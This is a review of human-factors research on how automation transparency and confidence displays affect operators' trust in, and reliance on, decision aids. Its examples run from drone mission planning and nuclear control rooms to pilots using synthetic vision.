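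*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviewed five early studies, including work by Mercado's and Wright's groups. Showing an agent's reasons generally improved performance, but in two of the studies by Wright's group, further information made it worse. Transparency did not appear to change response times or workload ratings.

### Watching a robot without giving it orders

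In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) studied people who only monitored an aid and had no advice to accept or reject. During six scenarios, 45 college students watched an on-screen icon representing a ground robot travelling with a squad of soldiers, and answered questions about the robot's condition and surroundings.

Each group of 15 had a different display. The first display used red, yellow or green symbols to show the current state of the robot's sensors, battery, mechanical parts and communications. The second also marked zones on the map where shelling, radio jamming or rough ground could hinder the robot, and zones where conditions would help it. The third added the robot's expected condition at the end of the route and used opacity to show which zones were uncertain.

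Workload ratings averaged 38, 37 and 41 out of 100, with no significant difference. On the questions that all three groups could answer, average scores were 78%, 78% and 76%. The groups differed somewhat on a combined test (p = .014), but follow-up comparisons did not show which ones differed. With only 15 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Boyce and colleagues describe it as better suited to guiding later work.

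The choice of questions also affected the result. When asked why the robot's resources had dropped, the first group scored 31%, the second 86% and the third 79%. Boyce and colleagues left this question out of the comparison between all three groups because the first group's display did not contain the answer. This was fair to that group, but it removed a question on which the added information was most useful. Transparency is almost certain to raise scores when the questions cover information that only the richer displays show, but it has little chance of doing so when every display shows that information. It would be better to ask operators what they should do next.

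Trust rose during the experiment only in the second group, from 57 to 61 on one scale, and another scale showed no such difference between groups. The predictions had little effect, and the third group's comments suggest why. When asked which parts of the display they found useful, 12 of the 15 students in that group named the current-status symbols and none named the predicted ones. The third group mentioned the zones three times, compared with 11 times in the second group. Adding predictions may have drawn people back to the simplest part of the display.

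Bhaskara describes a later experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues (2016) with the same kind of robot. Showing the robot's reasons and predicted outcomes improved situation awareness, but the improvement disappeared when the display also showed uncertainty.

### Nuclear control rooms

Licensed operators bring years of knowledge about the system to an experiment, whereas students can learn a simulated convoy task in an hour or two. The operators may therefore need less explanation, or they may make better use of it. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, ran three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator, which reproduces the plant's control room.

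In the first two experiments, separate automatic systems controlled individual components while the operators ran the plant and dealt with faults. The transparent displays showed automatic activity beside the relevant component, and additional displays gave details of the controllers and their programs. Operators with these displays responded faster to faults and noticed more deviations, such as alarms. They also completed more of their goals and rated the task as less complex.

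In the first experiment, the displays showed which equipment had failed but not why, and operators rated their situation awareness no higher than with the traditional displays. In the second, some operators also heard spoken feedback. Those who heard what had failed and why rated their awareness higher than those who heard only what had failed or heard no feedback. Both experiments measured awareness with SART self-ratings, so the gain may partly reflect greater confidence.

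In the third experiment, an automated agent carried out a cold start-up of the whole plant. The operators monitored it and stepped in when it stopped. With transparency, extra screens showed the agent's current step, any alerts, its upcoming actions and a history of its past actions. Without these screens, operators had to infer what the agent was doing from the plant's own readings.

The extra screens did not improve awareness, workload or the completion of goals. Operators who had them noticed fewer deviations in the plant and did less to verify the system's information. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators could not monitor the agent and the plant at the same time, and that the separate screens attracted their attention. The result resembles attentional tunnelling, because an operator who is reading about the agent's earlier actions isn't watching the current pressure.

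In the third experiment, unlike the second, the automation ran the whole plant rather than single components, the operators mostly monitored instead of operating, and the information was displayed away from the equipment it described. Because all three changed together, Skraaning and Jamieson's results don't show which one removed the benefit. Better placement could restore the benefit if location was the cause, but it would help much less if the cause was the difficulty of following two complicated processes at once.

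### Whether to show uncertainty

The third SAT level includes both predictions and uncertainty. A prediction shows the operator what to expect, and its uncertainty indicates how far to rely on it. The early studies in Bhaskara's review differ on the effects of showing uncertainty.

In Mercado's experiment, trust increased only when the display included uncertainty. Selkowitz and colleagues found that showing reasons raised trust but adding uncertainty did not raise it further. Usability ratings rose when Mercado's display combined reasons with uncertainty, but fell when Stowers and colleagues added uncertainty in an early experiment.

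Two other papers report less favourable results for showing uncertainty. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, which covers two human factors studies, reports that trust rose with transparency but did not rise further once the interface included uncertainty. *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming*, which also discusses two studies, reports that transparency improved performance, usability and trust, but showing uncertainty could reduce usability and trust.

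Lower trust is not necessarily a reason to omit uncertainty from the display, because the aid may deserve less trust. Experiments that show the aid's confidence in each plan can test more directly whether operators doubt only the uncertain plans or the aid in general.

The format of the uncertainty information can also affect the result. Boyce and colleagues showed uncertainty through the opacity of a zone, which indicates that the zone may not be as drawn but not how likely that is. A percentage is more exact, but the operator has to read it. Usability ratings can therefore fall because operators dislike being shown uncertainty or because they find the symbols hard to understand, and the ratings alone do not show which reason applies.

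### What the reviews found

Van de Merwe and colleagues sorted their 17 experiments by what the operator had to do.

| Operator's task | Experiments | Effect of more transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the aid's proposals | 6 | More accurate decisions in most experiments that measured them, with no added workload |
| Supervise the aid and step in when needed | 5 | Mostly better performance, with better awareness or lower workload in some; worse detection of deviations in the third nuclear experiment |
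| Only monitor the aid | 6 | No clear pattern |

The experiments most relevant to reliance are those in which operators judge proposals. In three of these, people both accepted more correct proposals and rejected more wrong ones. Across all 17 experiments, some found no change in accuracy, but none found a decrease. Response times to proposals increased in one experiment, decreased in two and did not change in another.

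Only two of the 17 experiments found higher workload. In one, people looked longer at each point on a robot's display when the display contained more information, though a long look can also mean interest. In the other, which involved guiding a robot through a maze, NASA-TLX scores rose mainly because participants reported more physical demand. The researchers thought participants had counted the extra reading as physical effort.

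A longer message does not necessarily contain more information. In one experiment that van de Merwe and colleagues describe, a robot reported that it had detected an obstacle and was turning away from it. Adding that it was turning "in order to avoid a collision", a reason most people could have guessed, did not improve situation awareness.

The 17 experiments share some limitations. Twelve used people with no expertise in the job, typically students, and samples ranged from 10 to 176 people. In every experiment, each transparency level included all the information from the levels below it. When people did better at the highest level, the improvement could therefore have come from the predictions alone or from the combination of reasons and predictions. To separate these explanations, an experiment would need a display with predictions but no reasons.

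Many experiments also combine the disclosed information with a recommendation. *Deciphering automation transparency* warns that this may encourage people to follow the aid too readily, and suggests that showing the information and letting operators decide might be better. In the drone example, the display would compare distances, fuel and sensors without recommending a drone. Operators would have to make the choice themselves, but they could not be misled by a wrong recommendation.

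*Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023) statistically combines study results to estimate the average effects of transparency. It gives these effects in standard deviations, both overall and separately for routine work and for recovery when the automation fails.

| Measure | Overall | Routine work | Automation failure |
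|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | +0.81 | +0.72 | +1.12 |
| Dependence on the automation | +0.45 | +0.22 | +0.92 |
| Errors | −0.99 | −1.02 | −0.44 |

An effect of one standard deviation is large. If scores follow a normal curve, the average person using the more transparent display would make fewer errors than about 84% of people using the less transparent one.

When automation failed, transparency still reduced errors, but by less than half as much as in routine work, and it raised trust and dependence more. An operator who depends more on an aid when it fails may be over-relying on it. However, the averages do not show whether transparency makes reliance better calibrated, because people could depend more on an aid overall and still reject more of its mistakes.

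In one experiment in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making* (Rajabiyazdi, 2023), 24 chemical engineering students judged whether parts of a hydraulic system needed replacing, with help from a machine-learning aid. One display showed how much each sensor reading had contributed to the aid's answer, another showed the decision rules, and a third showed both. Rajabiyazdi found no evidence that showing the reasons improved reliance, trust, performance or workload.

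In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi identified 46 suitable experiments and grouped them by how many kinds of information the transparent display added. This avoids averaging an experiment that added one battery symbol with one that added reasons, predictions and uncertainty. From ten comparable experiments, Rajabiyazdi could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. The analysis did not assess each study's quality or check for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour positive results.

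The two meta-analyses differ partly in what they combined. Sargent and colleagues included 81 studies, by Rajabiyazdi's count, and a larger collection can detect an average benefit that ten studies would miss. But an average across very different displays and tasks is a poor guide to any one of them, because transparency could cut errors sharply in some systems, raise them slightly in others, and still look beneficial on average. The third nuclear experiment is an exception to the favourable average, even though the same researchers had found clear benefits in the first two.

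## Showing confidence case by case: does it help operators reject wrong advice?

An aid's reasons can expose a mistake only if the operator reads them, and reading them for every recommendation takes time. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023) had 126 people steer a ship on a computer screen to find out which of six other ships was hunting or shadowing it. An aid highlighted the most likely ship, and half the participants also saw a statement of why the aid had picked it, which had little effect on performance. Patton and colleagues note that people doing a demanding task may not pay attention to explanations.

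Confidence information is quicker to read than the reasons for a recommendation, and it helps an operator decide whether checking those reasons is worthwhile. An aid that is right 75% of the time overall might be right 90% of the time in clear air and 60% in haze. If the display shows this difference case by case, the operator can accept the more reliable recommendations quickly and spend the time saved checking the others.

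### When a check is worth making

Suppose the operator has two options and the aid recommends one. Let p be the chance that the aid is right, s the chance that the operator is right after checking, L the loss from a wrong decision, and k the cost of the check in time and attention. Accepting the advice unchecked has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L. Checking it costs (1 − s) × L + k. A check is therefore worthwhile when

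(s − p) × L > k.

Confidence information gives the operator p for each case. Without it, the operator has only the aid's overall record. Confidence information helps only if it tracks the aid's accuracy; otherwise the operator will skip worthwhile checks. The operator must also notice when confidence is low and have enough skill and time to check. When s is lower than p, checking makes the decision worse even if k is zero, and k is high when checking means neglecting something else.

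The table gives the expected number of correct decisions for an operator who receives 100 recommendations, half labelled 90% confident and half labelled 60%, and who decides correctly in 85% of the cases they check. It covers accurate labels first, then an overconfident aid that is right in only 70% and 40% of those cases, respectively.

| Strategy | Accurate labels | Overconfident labels |
|---|---|---|
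| Accept everything | 75 | 55 |
| Check the "60%" cases, accept the rest | 87.5 | 77.5 |
| Check the "90%" cases, accept the rest | 72.5 | 62.5 |
| Check everything | 85 | 85 |
| Reject the "60%" cases unchecked, accept the rest | 65 | 65 |

With accurate labels, the operator should check only the "60%" cases. Checking the "90%" cases too loses 2.5 correct decisions, because the aid is more accurate than the operator on those. With overconfident labels, the operator should check every case. If there is time for only 50 checks, the "60%" cases should still come first, since checking them gains 22.5 correct decisions, compared with 7.5 for the "90%" cases. If there is no time to check any, the operator should now reject the aid's advice in the "60%" cases.

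Even with accurate labels, an operator following the best strategy accepts all five wrong recommendations among the "90%" cases. That is reasonable if all errors are equally bad. If accepting wrong advice is more than about 1.6 times as bad as rejecting right advice, the operator should check those cases too, provided that checking takes little time or effort.

### Higher stakes and more reliable aids

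Shayne Loft of the University of Western Australia and various colleagues have run experiments that vary different parts of this calculation. In all of them, participants choose an unmanned vehicle for a mission with help from an imperfect aid.

In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) attached more money to some decisions than to others. Participants could verify the advice with a calculator but were penalized for using it. When more money was at stake, they checked the advice more often, rejected more of the wrong advice, and reported higher workload.

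Greater automation transparency, by contrast, reduced checking. Participants who saw more of the aid's information used the calculator less, and high stakes no longer slowed them down. Their decisions were no more accurate and their workload did not change. Loft and colleagues count the saved time and checks as a benefit, which is fair if accuracy holds up. However, the aid's information seems to have replaced an independent check, and if the aid is wrong, the information it shows may contain the same mistake.

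*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) reports the experiment that Short cites. The aid was right either 65% or 90% of the time. At desktop computers, 193 people each completed 120 missions, with up to 60 seconds per mission. With medium transparency, they saw the aid's final scores for each vehicle on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover it. High transparency added the calculation behind each score. If a storm lengthened a route by 14 minutes but the aid had added only 10, participants could find the wrong figure on the graph.

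Correct decisions took 13.5 seconds on average with high transparency and 18.0 with medium transparency. High transparency also lowered NASA-TLX workload from 57.6 to 53.0. Gegoff and colleagues think their icons and graphs were quicker to take in than the text in most earlier displays. Transparency had no effect on trust, but reliability did. Participants rated their trust in the 90% reliable aid at 3.14 out of 5 and in the 65% reliable aid at 2.30.

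Participants also had to judge whether the aid's information was accurate, and accepting right advice counted as correct only if they also judged this correctly. By this measure, they correctly accepted 94% of right advice with high transparency and 88% with medium. The improvement came mainly with the 65% aid, which people with medium transparency relied on too little.

Transparency did not help participants reject wrong advice. With high transparency, they rejected 76% of the wrong advice from the 65%-reliable aid but 65% from the 90%-reliable aid. With medium transparency, they rejected 67% from the 90%-reliable aid, so seeing the full calculation did not help them catch the more reliable aid's mistakes. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people inspected the display less closely because the aid was usually right. However, the researchers did not track eye movements, so participants may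 instead have looked at the faulty figures without understanding them. The rates for the 90%-reliable aid are also imprecise, since each person saw faulty information in at most 12 missions.

In *Deciphering automation transparency*, participants whose aid gave no recommendation decided more slowly and less accurately than those who received one, although they seemed to scrutinise the supporting information more. Additional information improved decisions only when a recommendation came with it.

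### Adding confidence labels

A confidence label that varies from case to case lets the operator distinguish the aid's more reliable advice from its less reliable advice. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, tested such labels with 131 undergraduates at a desktop monitor. Each student completed 200 missions of up to 25 seconds each, and the aid was right in 75% of them. For 67 of the students, each recommendation was labelled "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". The researchers taught these students that the labels meant a 90% and a 60% chance, respectively, that the advice was right.

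The labels were accurate. In every 100 missions, the aid was right in 45 of the 50 that it marked highly confident and in 30 of the 50 that it marked somewhat confident. Each student did half the missions with a low-transparency display, which showed only how much weight the aid gave to travel time, fuel and discoverability. For the other half, the display also compared the vehicles and showed the aid's calculations.

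| Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Time for a correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low transparency, no confidence label | 85% | 28% | 11.9 s |
| High transparency, no confidence label | 91% | 27% | 10.7 s |
| Low transparency, confidence label | 87% | 28% | 11.4 s |
| High transparency, confidence label | 91% | 27% | 10.7 s |

Transparency helped students accept right advice but did not help them reject wrong advice. With it, they also decided faster, reported less workload and trusted the aid more. Tatasciore and colleagues cite a rise in sensitivity (d′) as evidence that transparency improved accuracy, but the whole improvement came from students accepting right advice more often. Confidence labels had no overall effect on any measure.

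The students did use the labels, though, as their responses to each one show.

| Label | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Time for a correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly confident | 91% | 36% | 10.3 s |
| Somewhat confident | 87% | 26% | 12.0 s |

When the aid was highly confident, students accepted more of its advice, both right and wrong. They were about equally good at telling right advice from wrong under both labels, with a d′ of 1.80 for "highly confident" and 1.87 for "somewhat confident". Transparency did not matter most in doubtful cases. Students accepted 26% of the wrong "somewhat confident" advice with low transparency and 25% with high. Tatasciore and colleagues had expected a larger effect in these cases because low confidence would send students to the detailed display.

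The labels may have brought no net benefit because students had little to gain from always accepting "highly confident" advice. On average, they got about 44 of every 50 "highly confident" missions right, and would have got 45 right by accepting all the advice. That would have added about one correct decision per 100 missions, but students would also have accepted every one of the aid's confident mistakes.

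The labels could have saved time, but the students had little use for the extra time. They needed only about 11 of the 25 seconds available, had no other task, and could not carry spare seconds over to a harder mission. In the formula, k was therefore close to zero, so checking everything is almost as good as checking only the doubtful cases. In the worked example, these two strategies gave 85 and 87.5 correct decisions. Without the aid, the students chose correctly in about 83% of their practice missions, close to the 85% assumed in that example.

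Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that busy people depend more on a cue about what to check, which may explain why showing confidence helps in some experiments and not others. They describe two studies by Bartlett and McCarley in which people judged whether an image contained more blue or orange dots. Showing the aid's certainty did not improve their use of its advice, whether it appeared as a rating, as odds or as a percentage. Alarms with an intermediate warning such as "potentially too high" did help in experiments by Wiczorek and colleagues, where people had a second task to do at the same time.

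### Pilots dealing with ice

Pilots flying an approach are busy in this way. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a motion-base simulator (a mock cockpit that moves). An aid based on a neural network helped them detect and respond to ice on the aircraft, which can cause a stall (a sudden loss of lift). Half the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The other half saw a continually updated display of the aid's confidence, showing the current level and how it had changed over time. A presentation published by NDIA, a US defence industry association, calls this a "confidence trend display".

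Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. If their first response to the ice did not work, they were more likely to reverse it. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. Tatasciore and colleagues add that these pilots were less likely to follow wrong advice, but some made it a rule to reject low-confidence advice, even though it was sometimes right.

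The two experiments differ in several ways.

| | Choosing unmanned vehicles | Responding to ice |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Undergraduates | Instructor pilots |
| Other work at the time | None | Flying the approach |
| Confidence display | One of two labels for each recommendation | Continually updated level and its history |
| Aid right at high confidence | 90% | 89% |
| Aid right at low confidence | 60% | 25% |
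| After a poor choice | On to the next mission | Still time to change the response |

The most important difference is probably the accuracy of low-confidence advice, which Tatasciore and colleagues also stress. By rejecting all low-confidence advice, pilots would avoid three wrong recommendations for every right one lost, while students would avoid only two wrong ones for every three right ones lost. The pilots could therefore benefit from the confidence display without checking anything, whereas the students had to check each doubtful case.

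Time pressure and the design of the display may also have mattered. A pilot who has to keep flying cannot work through an aid's calculations, so a quick indication of when to doubt it is more useful. A display that includes a history can also show that confidence is falling before it gets very low. But the experiments differed in all these respects at once, and nobody has shown how much each contributed. Stalls are a more important outcome than acceptance rates, but they measure reliance only indirectly and do not show how much right advice the pilots rejected along with the wrong advice.

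### When the stated confidence is wrong

In both of these experiments, advice given with high confidence was right about nine times in ten. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when stated confidence doesn't match accuracy. In the first experiment, 126 people guessed which city a photograph came from, saw an aid's answer and its confidence as a percentage, and then made a final choice. The aid was right 70% of the time in all three groups, but its stated confidence averaged 70% in one group, 80% in another and 60% in the third.

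| Average stated confidence | How often participants adopted the aid's advice | Gain in accuracy from the advice |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (accurate) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points |

An error of ten points in either direction removed roughly two fifths of the benefit. Overconfidence also raised misuse, defined as the adoption of wrong advice, from 28% to 41%. Only 26% of users of the overconfident aid recognised that it was overconfident, and most thought its confidence was about right.

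In a second experiment, Li and colleagues told participants whether the aid was overconfident or underconfident, and during practice gave them feedback on each answer and on the aid's overall record. About three quarters now recognised the aid's over- or underconfidence. People with the overconfident aid adopted less wrong advice but also rejected more right advice, and the final results did not significantly improve. This was partly because they lost some trust in the aid's answers as well as its percentages, although the answers were still right 70% of the time.

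People can learn to correct for overconfidence when they get plenty of feedback. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people each complete 50 trials online. In each trial, an aid stated which of two colours of dots was more numerous and how confident it was, and participants judged whether it was right. The colours were equally numerous, so only the stated confidence could help participants judge. The aid was right half the time, and participants learned the correct answer immediately after each judgement.

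One group had an overconfident aid that was more likely right than wrong only when it stated about 75% or more. At first, these participants accepted 62% of its wrong answers. By the last ten trials, they accepted 19% of the wrong answers and 92% of the right ones. Li and Steyvers model this learning with the equation

log-odds of believed accuracy = b + w × log-odds of stated confidence,

where the log-odds of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)), b is baseline trust, and w is sensitivity to the stated confidence. In the overconfident group, b fell from 0.62 to −1.9, while w rose from about 0.6 to about 2.8. With those values, participants at first took a stated 60% to mean about 70%, and a stated 90% to mean about 87%. By the end, they took 60% to mean about 32% and 90% to mean about 99%. They had learned both to discount the aid and to pay closer attention to differences in its confidence.

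Among participants whose aid was more often right when its confidence was low, 44% had not learned to use its confidence signal by the end, compared with less than 15% in the other groups. People therefore learn to use an aid that is consistently overconfident more easily than one that is more confident when it is more likely to be wrong.

These were favourable conditions for learning. The confidence signal was so informative that a perfect judge could have been right 97% of the time, far more often than would be possible with the 90% and 60% labels. A drone operator who rejects advice to search a valley may never find out whether the vehicle was there, and so may get no feedback on whether their doubts were justified. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback is late or missing.

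Operators may not make full use of even a well-founded probability. *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)* tested a tool that gave the probability of hazardous weather along a flight path. The most accurate version reduced the squared error of people's own probability judgements by 41% compared with no tool. A version closer to what current forecasts can achieve reduced it by only 7%. People were better calibrated when the tool was more accurate, but they remained much less well calibrated than the tool itself. The participants were not pilots, who may have more practice with such forecasts.

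### Noticing that confidence has dropped

An operator used to accepting advice can overlook a clearly displayed warning. In Okamura and Yamada (2020), *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, participants inspected roads for potholes with a simulated drone, either by eye or using its automatic detector. When the weather turned bad, the picture and sound changed obviously, and an indicator showed that the detector had become much less reliable. Participants could now do better by eye, but those with only the indicator kept using the detector about as often as before.

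Other groups also received a prompt to reconsider, but only when their choices suggested they trusted the detector too much. In bad weather, all of these groups distinguished potholes better than the group without prompts, and the difference in d′ was statistically significant for a spoken or written message. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between groups.

In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, a message telling people to check carefully brought no such benefit, perhaps because the two tasks needed different remedies. In the pothole task, people had missed a large change in the aid's reliability and could respond by switching to manual inspection. In the vehicle task, they had to find a mistake in a particular recommendation, and the message did not indicate where to look.

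## Synthetic vision: trust in a computed picture of the world

A pilot who steers by synthetic vision relies on the computed terrain continuously, without the separate decision to accept or reject it that an operator can make about a recommendation. The picture usually has no confidence label, and the pilot cannot see the data behind it.

### From database to picture

Kramer and other NASA researchers tested synthetic vision in a Boeing 757 simulator. In *Synthetic Vision Systems*, Kramer, Williams and colleagues explain that the picture starts with a database of ground heights, obstacles and airport layouts. Around Dallas–Fort Worth, their database stored a ground height roughly every 10 metres. In flight, satellite navigation and inertial sensors supply the aircraft's position and attitude (which way it points and how far it tilts). As in the drone display, the software then draws the stored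 landscape from that viewpoint. It overlays guidance symbols on the picture.

Errors can enter at each step. If someone has put up a mast since the last survey, the picture shows open ground where the mast stands. The database can also list a real object in the wrong place. In one test, Kramer and colleagues drew a water tower one mile from the runway instead of its actual two, so that it seemed to stand in the flight path.

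An error in the aircraft's measured position shifts the whole displayed landscape. Small height errors matter because a landing aircraft descends at only about 3 degrees. If the guidance is 50 feet too low, an aircraft that follows it reaches the ground about 950 feet short of the intended point (50 ÷ tan 3°). A delay also shifts the landscape, because the software draws the view from where the aircraft was a moment ago.

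The picture stays sharp despite these errors, because the software draws equally crisp edges from right and wrong coordinates. With a camera, the viewer can tell that something is wrong because fog dims the image and mud hides part of it. The terrain, runway outline and guidance symbols in a synthetic picture also depend on the same position fix, so they shift together and still agree with one another. French, Hopper and colleagues (2006) note in the US Air Force report *Flight Display Integration* that synthetic vision is only as good as its databases, which is why military designs combine it with live sensors.

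### How far an error moves the runway

At distance d from the runway, a sideways position error e shifts the runway outline by an angle of arctan(e / d). Suppose the display has 20 pixels per degree, the error is 40 metres and the runway is 46 metres (150 feet) wide. The last column shows the effect of a one-degree heading error instead.

| Distance to runway | Drawn width of runway | Shift from 40 m position error | Shift from 1° heading error |
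|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 5 pixels | 5 pixels | 20 pixels |
| 5 km | 11 pixels | 9 pixels | 20 pixels |
| 1 km | 53 pixels | 46 pixels | 20 pixels |

The position error moves the outline by almost a full runway width at every distance, but at 10 km that is only five pixels, so the error becomes obvious only late in the approach, when the pilot has little time to correct it. The heading error moves the outline by 20 pixels at every distance, which corresponds to 175 metres on the ground at 10 km but only 17 metres at 1 km. It is therefore easier to see early and does less harm near the runway.

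A delay shifts the picture mainly in turns. If the picture is 0.2 seconds late and the aircraft is turning at 3 degrees per second, the scene lags by 0.6 degrees, or 12 pixels. The sideways lag disappears in straight flight, but at 138 knots the picture is still 14 metres behind. The pilot can notice any of these shifts only by comparing the outline with something independent, such as the real runway.

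### Head-up and head-down displays

In their main experiment, Kramer and colleagues compared ordinary flight symbols with the same symbols over computed terrain, either on a head-up display or on the instrument panel. Twenty-three pilots flew straight approaches to Dallas–Fort Worth. Visibility was 1,200, 1,800 or 2,400 feet in most runs and three miles in the rest.

Pilots rated their situation awareness higher with synthetic vision, and higher with head-up displays than with head-down ones. Synthetic vision lowered NASA-TLX workload only on the head-up display. When pilots compared the displays in pairs at the end, they rated head-up synthetic vision the least demanding and the plain instrument panel the most demanding. The other two displays tied.

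Pilots said that without the terrain display they had to "blindly follow" the guidance symbol, whereas with it they understood why the symbol moved. Synthetic vision thus helps pilots understand the guidance. But the displayed terrain and the guidance rely on the same position fix, so the terrain can make wrong guidance look reasonable.

Pilots completed nearly all approaches in 2,400 feet of visibility. In 1,200 feet of visibility, when they could descend to 100 feet before deciding whether to land, they completed 85% to 88% of approaches with approach lights but only 51% with basic runway lighting. These figures combine all four displays, so they show the effect of visibility and lighting, not of synthetic vision.

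The researchers also introduced a 40-metre sideways position error in 46 approaches, half with computed terrain and half without. Pilots landed in 43 of them, or 93%, the same rate as in normal approaches under those conditions. The rules allowed pilots to land only after they had seen the real runway, when they could correct by eye, so the landing rate does not show that they noticed the error early.

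Ellis, Kramer and colleagues, in *Transition of Attention in Terminal Area NextGen Operations Using Synthetic Vision Systems*, tracked where pilots looked during simulated approaches to Chicago O'Hare in 1,400 feet of visibility. Twenty-four pilots flew in crews of two. Across runs with and without computed terrain, workload averaged 3.13 with the head-up display and 3.68 with the instrument panel alone, on a scale where 3 means moderate and easily managed. Adding the terrain to the instrument panel did not significantly change workload, which averaged 3.64 with it and 3.74 without.

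With computed terrain on the panel, pilots first looked outside at an average height of 266 feet, compared with 377 feet without it. At a typical approach speed, that is about nine seconds later. But in the last stage before the landing flare, they spent 71% of the time looking outside, compared with 58% without the terrain.

Ellis and colleagues suggest that pilots could get what they needed from the picture at a glance and then look back out the window. The late first look is not necessarily a sign of attentional tunnelling. Standard approach lights extend about 2,400 feet from the runway, so in such poor visibility even the nearest lights were probably still out of sight at 266 feet. The researchers did not examine whether looking up later would put a pilot at a disadvantage if something unexpected were outside.

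Pilots who flew alone with synthetic vision rated their workload about the same as those with a partner. But after touchdown, the solo pilots spent 25% of the time looking inside the cockpit, compared with 12% for pilots in a crew.

### Checking the picture against a live image

A live sensor image, which NASA calls enhanced vision, provides an independent check on the computed picture. Bailey, Kramer and Prinzel point out in *Crew and Display Concepts Evaluation for Synthetic / Enhanced Vision Systems* that an infrared camera's image depends on neither the database nor the position fix. If the computed outline lies on top of the runway in the infrared image, the database and the fix are probably right at that spot, but if it lies to one side, some part of the system is wrong. The camera can also show objects missing from the database, such as a truck. However, infrared doesn't penetrate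 cloud, so the check may be possible only near the ground.

To compare the live and synthetic images, the pilot has to know which is which. *Fusion of Synthetic and Enhanced Vision for All-Weather Commercial Aviation Operations*, by Bailey, Kramer and Prinzel, reviews several ways of combining them. An inset keeps the live image distinct but small. Averaging the two pixel by pixel, as the drone display does, lets either image obscure the other. More advanced fusion extracts the edges from both and merges them, which improves contrast but can leave the pilot unable to tell which edges are live. Switching between the images avoids clutter but prevents side-by-side comparison.

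Bailey and colleagues also summarise an earlier experiment in which pilots monitored automatic landings in low visibility. Most runs contained an obstacle missing from the database, a misaligned database or a vehicle on the runway.

| Display | Uncharted obstacles missed | Database misalignments missed | Runway incursions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live image, head-up | 57% | 50% | 38% |
| Synthetic vision with live inset, head-down | 100% | 33% | 33% |
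| Live image, head-down | 0% | 33% | 22% |

The percentages may rest on only a few runs each, since 57% would fit 4 out of 7 and 38% would fit 3 out of 8. Still, the inset's failure on uncharted obstacles is striking because a live image is supposed to reveal them. The researchers blamed clutter, the inset's small size and confusion between the two images. Pilots preferred the head-up version even though it led them to miss half the misalignments. With the large head-down image, pilots saw every obstacle but continued into danger in 20% of runs because they did not realise how serious the threat was.

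In another, earlier experiment with an inset, four pilots flew to touchdown on the computed runway even though the live image showed the real runway to the side. These runs made up about a tenth of those with unexpected events.

Bailey and colleagues describe the same experiment in both of their papers. It avoided showing the pilot flying two competing runways. Twelve two-pilot crews flew curved approaches to Reno in a fixed-base simulator. On some runs, the pilot flying had an infrared image on the head-up display throughout. On others, the display showed computed terrain first and changed to infrared between 600 and 500 feet above the airport. The researchers also varied whether symbols marked a tunnel along the desired path.

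Computed terrain and the tunnel together gave the highest awareness ratings and the lowest workload ratings, 3.1 compared with 3.6 for infrared alone. Average sideways error on the approach fell from 42 feet to 28, mostly because of the tunnel. Bailey and colleagues doubt that this difference matters in practice, because pilots flew accurately enough with every display. Ratings of clutter on the head-up display did not differ significantly.

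In some runs, the researchers shifted the computed position sideways. Crews remarked on a 50-foot shift in 15 of 24 cases and a 75-foot shift in 22 of 24. The pilot flying usually noticed first, when the guidance symbol led to one side of the runway. Every crew, including those who had said nothing, corrected and landed near the centreline. The change to infrared may have helped, because the pilot could then compare the computed symbol with a live image of the runway. But the experiment included no display that kept the computed runway for comparison, so it doesn't show how much the change contributed.

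The pilot who was not flying had a separate screen and, on some runs, could adjust the mixture of infrared and computed terrain. Many pilots alternated between infrared alone and the strongest mixture. Below 500 feet, they chose infrared alone about 60% of the time. Some used a setting that coloured features green where the software found them in both images. When green appeared, they knew that the infrared camera was starting to show something useful.

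The computed terrain was unusually trustworthy in the simulation. It came from the same source data as the outside view and the infrared image, so the three disagreed only when the researchers introduced an error. A real database may contain unplanned errors, and pilots would not know what kind of mismatch to look for.

Software can also make the comparison in the background and alert the pilot to a mismatch. Bailey and colleagues report that pilots' decisions were almost perfect in earlier studies with automatic alerts, but no available system detects every object or database error. A pilot who relies on the alerts may take their absence as proof that the picture is right, even when it contains an error too small for the software to detect.

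None of the displays in these NASA experiments showed pilots how far the computed runway might be from the real one. The green shading came closest, but it marked only where the images had features in common. The experiments therefore did not test whether pilots would rely on synthetic vision more selectively if, for instance, the runway outline widened as the position fix became less certain.

### Unexpected vehicles and missed changes

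In the Reno experiment, each crew also met two vehicles on the runway, first a baggage cart and later a fire truck. Only one of the 12 crews saw the cart and broke off the landing. All 12 saw the fire truck, 11 of them through the window and one on the side screen, but none began to climb away until the aircraft was below 50 feet. The truck was larger, and the earlier cart may also have made crews look more carefully.

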